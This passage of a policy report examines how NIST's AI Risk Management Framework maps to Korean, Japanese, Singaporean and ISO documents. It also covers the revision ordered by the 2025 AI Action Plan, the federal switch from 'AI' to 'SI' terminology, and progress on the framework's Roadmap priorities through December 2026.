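The Korean crosswalk is more useful than Microsoft's in one respect, because it shows which items have no match. TTA's guidebook contains 67 questions for developers about their AI systems. TTA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2024) maps those questions to the framework and the framework back to the questions. It lists no equivalent question for 19 of the framework's 72 subcategories, including GOVERN 1.7, MAP 1.5 and the AI inventory in GOVERN 1.6. It leaves only four of the 67 questions without a match in the framework.

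The difference is probably because TTA wrote its guidebook for people building a product, while much of the AI RMF concerns how an organisation runs itself. Eleven of TTA's questions relate to one subcategory, MEASURE 2.9, on explaining a model and its output. A Korean developer who had finished the guidebook could use the 19 gaps as a list of what to look at next.

TTA also marked four links where its question covers only part of a broader subcategory, and left those links out of the return mapping. This brings the crosswalk slightly closer to the set theory style. Some of its other matches are hard to follow. For instance, it links a question about collecting user logs to GOVERN 6.1, which is about third-party risks.

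Japan's AI Safety Institute and NIST produced two crosswalks between the AI RMF and the Japanese government's AI Guidelines for Business. The institute wanted to confirm how the two documents relate (Japan AISI, 2024). NIST's *Crosswalk 1* puts their definitions side by side. The Japanese guidelines don't define privacy or explainability, and the AI RMF doesn't define "human-centric" or "fair competition", which are among the Japanese principles.

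NIST's *Crosswalk 2* compares the two documents on 39 topics from the Playbook and has a column for similarities and differences, which is more useful to a reader than a list of clause numbers. According to the entry on decommissioning, the subject of GOVERN 1.7, NIST emphasises mechanisms and responsibilities for retiring a system safely, while the Japanese guidelines focus on what to tell stakeholders after a service ends.

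Only six topics have an explanation like that. The other 33 have "No differences noted", which, according to a footnote, means that the comparison identified no major conceptual difference, not that none exists. That caution is justified, because "Secure and Resilient" is one of the 33 even though the first crosswalk reports no clear mention of resilience in the Japanese guidelines. Japan also revised its guidelines to version 1.1 in March 2025, six months after the second crosswalk, according to a chronology from CSIS (2025).

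Singapore's AI Verify is a set of tests and process checks that companies can use to assess their own AI systems. *Singapore and the US to Deepen Cooperation In AI*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), called the 2023 crosswalk the first joint mapping that either government had completed with another. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank, wrote in *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* that the aim was to reduce the cost to industry of meeting several sets of requirements. FPF noted that the mapping left out AI Verify's technical tests because the AI RMF has no testing toolkit to match them with. Companies could still use those tests to work towards some of the framework's outcomes. The fairness test, for example, could help with MEASURE 2.11.

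The 2023 document, hosted by NIST (2023), maps whole categories, often to whole sections of AI Verify. The crosswalk that IMDA supplied in 2025, also hosted by NIST (2025), is much more detailed, mapping individual suggested actions from the Generative AI Profile to numbered checks. The hospital from the earlier example could look up GV-1.3-002, the action of setting a minimum level of performance, and find two of those checks, one on safety and one on security.

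AI Verify's numbering seems to have changed between the two crosswalks. The 2023 crosswalk matched the categories on third-party risk to section 9.5, on accountability. The 2025 crosswalk matched many of the actions on suppliers to 9.7.1, and 9.5 mostly appeared beside actions on oversight and incidents. Anyone who uses the 2023 crosswalk with a current copy of AI Verify may therefore find the wrong check, and NIST's list has no warning about this.

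### From NIST to INCITS

ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risk, so it is the ISO standard closest in purpose to the AI RMF. NIST published a comparison of the two, *Crosswalk AI RMF (1.0) and ISO/IEC FDIS 23894* (2023), on the day it released the framework. It used the final draft of the standard because ISO had not yet published the standard itself. The comparison is coarse, listing clauses only under the framework's four functions.

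ISO published the standard in 2023, but the crosswalk to the draft remained the only one on NIST's list for more than two years. In August 2025, NIST posted a replacement from INCITS. It uses the published standard and adds four clauses that NIST had left out, on evaluating the risk management framework, the risk process in general, identifying assets and evaluating risks. The omission of the last clause is surprising, since evaluating risks is a central step in managing them. INCITS also states that one clause, on communication and consultation, has no match in the AI RMF. The new crosswalk still compares the documents at the level of functions, so readers can't look up individual subcategories.

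On the same day, NIST posted an INCITS crosswalk to ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems. It maps the framework by category, and INCITS left eight of the 19 categories blank, including all four under Manage. The gaps make sense because the standard covers only one task. The column heading in NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology* still reads "DIS", ISO's abbreviation for a draft, although ISO had published the final standard in May 2025. The crosswalk therefore seems to map the draft, as did an earlier crosswalk that INCITS had replaced.

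Judging by the dated entries, NIST has not supplied a crosswalk of its own since October 2023, though it was a partner in the Japanese crosswalks and a consultant on the Korean one. Outside bodies have more reason to keep a crosswalk current when it covers their own document, and INCITS has shown that an outside body can take over from NIST. Nobody has done the same for the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk. In June 2026, NIST still listed Microsoft's version, which was based on a draft of the standard, although ISO had published the final text in December 2023.

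## The ordered revision and the state of the Roadmap, July 2025 to December 2026

The Playbook and most of the crosswalks are keyed to the framework's numbered outcomes, so a change to the framework affects them too. In America's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The quotation comes from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan in a database of AI policy documents.

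### The instruction and its critics

Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio wrote the plan, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Kratsios directed the White House science office, Sacks advised the president on AI, and Rubio was secretary of state and handled national security affairs. They put the instruction to NIST under a heading about free speech and American values. They argued that developers should build AI with freedom of expression in mind, that government policy should not interfere with this, and that the AI the government buys should reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas". They did not explain how references in a voluntary framework could restrict anyone's speech.

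The three officials did not oppose risk management itself. Elsewhere in the plan, they blamed the slow adoption of AI partly on "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards", a gap the framework is meant to fill.

Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that there was "no reason to weaken" the framework by removing references to real risks. Andrews, in *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, also quotes him saying that the government should not act as a "Ministry of AI Truth", a remark aimed at the plan's demands on AI models. BSA, which had supplied one of the crosswalks, and the US Chamber of Commerce welcomed the plan. BSA praised NIST's continuing role in setting standards, but neither group's quoted comments mention the deletions.

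The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in its *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that organisations relying on the framework might have to supplement it if they still wanted protection against risks in the three areas. Since the framework is voluntary, they could also keep using version 1.0.

### What there is to remove

CSET said the framework does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. If so, NIST has nothing to delete for the first item on the list. The White House may have been thinking of the Generative AI Profile, whose title begins with the framework's name and whose twelve risks include environmental impacts and threats to information integrity, such as disinformation. But the instruction covers only the framework, so NIST would have to decide whether to revise the profile too.

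The framework's executive summary, which NIST reproduces on the Resource Center, uses none of the three terms, but it does refer to "inclusive economic growth", to "inequitable" outcomes and to risks to the environment and the planet. Under a narrow reading of the instruction, NIST would leave these passages unchanged, but under a broad one it might have to rewrite several paragraphs.

The clearest target is GOVERN 3, which calls for organisations to prioritise workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when they manage AI risk. Of its two subcategories, GOVERN 3.1 calls for a diverse team to inform decisions, where diversity includes discipline and experience as well as demographics. GOVERN 3.2 covers who does what when people and AI systems work together, and who oversees the systems. If NIST deleted the whole category, it would lose an outcome on human oversight that is unrelated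 to the White House's complaint. It could keep that outcome by rewriting only the category's heading and GOVERN 3.1.

Other outcomes are less certain to change. MAP 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who establish a system's context, so NIST would probably have to reword it. MEASURE 2.11 covers fairness and bias, which overlap with equity but are also matters of law in fields such as lending and hiring. Under MEASURE 2.12, organisations should assess the environmental impact and sustainability of training and managing a model. A company could do that by measuring electricity and water use without mentioning climate change, so the instruction, read literally, wouldn't require NIST to revise this outcome.

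### What a change would do to the companion resources

If NIST changed the wording of an outcome and kept its number, a Playbook reader would still find the right entry, but NIST would have to edit that entry and probably others, because it deliberately repeated material across categories. Each crosswalk's provider would need to check whether its matches still made sense. TTA, for example, would have to review any question it had linked to the old wording of GOVERN 3.1.

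Renumbering would cause much more trouble. If NIST deleted GOVERN 3 and closed the gap, every outcome in GOVERN 4, 5 and 6 would get a new number. Microsoft matched nine clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 to GOVERN 4.3, which would become GOVERN 3.3, so a reader with the old table would look for those clauses under the wrong outcome. Action codes in the Generative AI Profile would have the same problem because each contains a subcategory's number. Deleting MEASURE 2.12 would cause less trouble because only MEASURE 2.13 comes after it in that category.

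NIST could prevent most of this by leaving a gap in the numbering wherever it removed an outcome. Otherwise it would need to publish a table of old and new numbers. Even then, outside bodies would have to update their own documents, and some of their crosswalks already lag behind changes to the standards they cover.

### The revision so far

White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. That would have meant a revised framework by late July 2026. In the summer of 2026, the Resource Center still had a notice that "a revised version is in progress", with no date. NIST said there that it would update the Playbook after revising the framework.

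No public draft of the revision seems to have appeared by early December 2026. An editor could make the narrowest version of the changes in a day, so the delay is hard to explain by the amount of text. NIST may be making a wider update at the same time or having difficulty agreeing how far the instruction reaches, but the notices don't indicate which.

NIST acted sooner on another part of the plan, which called for standards on responding to AI incidents. It held a workshop on 14 May 2026 with more than 400 participants and published the findings in November. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updates to its cybersecurity incident guidelines and new resources for model developers as areas for future work.

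NIST says the AI program of its Information Technology Laboratory still leads the framework. NIST's overview page gives a shared email address but names no individual. Reva Schwartz, who explained the Playbook to the press in 2022, had co-founded Civitaas by 2026. Raymond Sheh and Martin Stanley are named on the framework's newest document. Stanley also co-wrote the Generative AI Profile with seven others.

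### A profile for critical infrastructure

Despite the ordered revision, NIST has started new work based on the old framework. On 7 April 2026, it released *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short proposal for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure, the systems a country depends on, such as power and water. The profile would first guide operators towards suitable risk management practices, then help them turn what they need from an AI system into requirements that their own staff, developers and suppliers could act on.

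Much of infrastructure operators' AI would run in operational technology, the hardware and software that control physical equipment. The note therefore emphasises deterministic behaviour (the same input always produces the same output), controllers that fail safely, and "graceful degradation", in which a system loses performance gradually rather than stopping without warning. Examples include an optimisation system that alerts its human supervisors as conditions worsen and a plant monitor that checks whether its surroundings have moved outside the range for which it was verified.

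Suppose a water company wanted AI to set the speed of its pumps. The framework would give it general guidance on safety and reliability. A profile of the kind Sheh and Stanley described might help it write a requirement that the pumps return to a fixed, safe speed whenever a sensor reading falls outside the tested range. The company could put that requirement in a contract, and the supplier could test for it.

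The note also says the project will address old equipment, assets spread over long distances and limited resources. NIST's *Concept Note*, the web page for the project, invites operators and suppliers to join a community of interest with a mailing list and a Slack channel. Sheh and Stanley wanted them to describe current uses, gaps in existing guidance and "points of pain". They gave no publication date for a draft.

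They also intended to use the framework's definitions of trustworthiness, which may change as NIST revises the framework. The risk of rework is probably small, because the note focuses on safety, security and reliability, which the Action Plan does not ask NIST to change.

NIST's similarly named Cyber AI Profile is a separate project that adapts the agency's Cybersecurity Framework to AI and is not a profile of the AI RMF. NIST's *Comment & Save the Date Now!* announced a preliminary draft and a workshop for January 2026.

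### From AI to SI

President Trump's executive order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), also complicated the framework's name. It directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material, as far as the law permits.

The new term has the same scope as the old one. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order borrows the existing legal definition of AI, so even a simple prediction system counts as SI. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing documents. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence and possible changes to the wording of statutes.

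NIST modified the AI topic page on its website the day after the order. The page, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), now has the new term as its title, but on that date it still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework" under its old name, along with the concept note. The topic menu in NIST's *Search Publications* now also includes "Agentic SI" and "Trustworthy and responsible SI".

New documents use the new vocabulary too. The report on the May workshop refers to "SI incidents", although the workshop preceded the order by more than four months. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Report" on attacks against machine learning systems, open for comment until 18 December. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) gives the draft's number as SP 2400-102. NIST had numbered the framework AI 100-1 and earlier editions of this report AI 100-2, so the revised framework may well get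 a new number as well as a new name.

The existing AI RMF can keep its title under the order. A revised version would be a new non-statutory document, and NIST would presumably have to call it something like an SI risk management framework. Organisations would then see two names for the same subject, since Congress used "artificial intelligence" in the 2020 act that ordered the framework. California has told its state agencies to keep the old term. Federal usage was still mixed in December, when Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both terms on several departments' websites.

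### The Roadmap's ten priorities

NIST published the Roadmap with the framework in January 2023 as a list of work that would improve the framework and help people use it. NIST wrote that it could do this work with others, or that other organisations could do it independently, and that its own involvement would "depend in part on resources available". The Roadmap has no deadlines and no budget.

The table sets each priority, in paraphrase, beside related work up to December 2026.

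| Priority | Related work |
|---|---|
| 1. Alignment with international standards, and crosswalks | Twelve entries on NIST's crosswalk list |
| 2. More testing and evaluation (TEVV) | The ARIA program, an evaluation platform and a draft method for designing tests |
| 3. Profiles | Generative AI Profile, the State Department's profile, and the concept note on infrastructure |
| 4. Guidance on trade-offs between trustworthiness characteristics | The concept note, which plans to cover trade-offs between AI techniques |
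| 5. Measuring the framework's effectiveness | Users' own accounts in the use cases |
| 6. Case studies | Use cases, including those from San José and Workday |
| 7. Guidance on human factors and human-AI teams | Actions on "human-AI configuration" in the Generative AI Profile |
| 8. Guidance on explainability and interpretability | The concept note, which includes explainability among infrastructure's needs |
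| 9. Methods for setting risk tolerances | An action in the Generative AI Profile on minimum performance levels |
| 10. Tutorials and other multidisciplinary resources | The beta glossary, which collects definitions from different fields |

The kind of work the Roadmap describes exists for priorities 1, 2, 3 and 6. For the other six, the table lists material from documents written mainly for other purposes, which is weaker evidence of progress.

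Even for the Roadmap's first priority, NIST lists crosswalks to only three of the six ISO/IEC standards it named as examples: 5338, 42001 and 42005. It lists none for 38507, 22989 or 24028. The Roadmap still refers to ISO/IEC 42001 as a draft and to 42005 as a proposal, although ISO published them in 2023 and 2025. NIST had said that the activities would change as the technology and people's experience developed, but it has not updated these details.

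### Testing and evaluation

NIST has recently been most active on TEVV. Its ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) program, which dates from 2024, examines AI applications at three levels. Evaluators test the model, then red-team it by trying to make it misbehave, and then observe people using it in conditions closer to everyday life. Observing users fits the Roadmap's call for a "socio-technical lens", because some harms depend on how people react to an answer as well as on the answer itself.

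In July 2026, NIST announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the platform would provide exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas. Exclusive data could make the grades more trustworthy, because a model trained on a test's questions can score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure.

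NIST AI 200-2, a draft that NIST released that summer, is more directly useful to organisations following the framework. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the US, describes it in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) as a four-stage method for designing a test around an organisation's own objectives. NIST calls the resulting assessment a "TEVV-Athlon". Like an athletics competition with several events, it puts a system through a set of tasks, each of which generates data on the qualities the organisation wants to measure.

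The hospital from the earlier example might want to know whether its summarising tool invents facts and whether doctors notice when it does. It could run one event in which the tool summarises records with known contents, and another in which doctors check summaries containing planted errors. A single accuracy score would not show whether the tool makes too many errors or doctors miss too many of them.

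This approach could help with the Measure function, where San José gave itself its lowest average and said it needed an outside partner. NIST asked for comments from procurement specialists and other users of evaluation reports, so it seems to have buyers like San José in mind as well as developers. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026.

### Trade-offs, risk tolerance and effectiveness

The Roadmap's priority on trade-offs addresses a difficulty in the framework, which lists reliability and explainability as characteristics of trustworthy AI but doesn't rank them. A bank, for example, might find that its most accurate credit model is also the hardest to explain to a rejected applicant. NIST planned to develop guidance on making such choices systematically, while recognising that the right answer depends on the values at stake in each setting. Sheh and Stanley's planned discussion of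 competing AI techniques could help with the narrower question of how an infrastructure operator should choose between two kinds of system.

Risk tolerance presents a similar problem. MAP 1.5 asks an organisation to determine how much risk it will accept, and under priority 9 NIST committed to finding methods for doing so. The Generative AI Profile advises setting a minimum level of performance, but this doesn't show a hospital how to decide whether one false statement in a thousand summaries is tolerable. The answer depends on how serious the errors are, how often doctors catch them and how many mistakes staff made without the tool.

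Measuring effectiveness is the priority that most affects the others. NIST planned to work with programme evaluation specialists and the framework's users to develop ways to record and compare the results of applying it. A useful study might compare similar organisations with and without the framework by counting later incidents or wrongful decisions. The San José and Workday use cases have no such comparison group.

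NIST also wrote that this work would "contribute to revisions to AI RMF 1.0". A finding such as San José's complaint about overlapping subcategories could have prompted a revision. The revision now in progress began instead with the Action Plan. Its instruction to NIST covered three subjects the White House wanted removed and did not cite users' experience.
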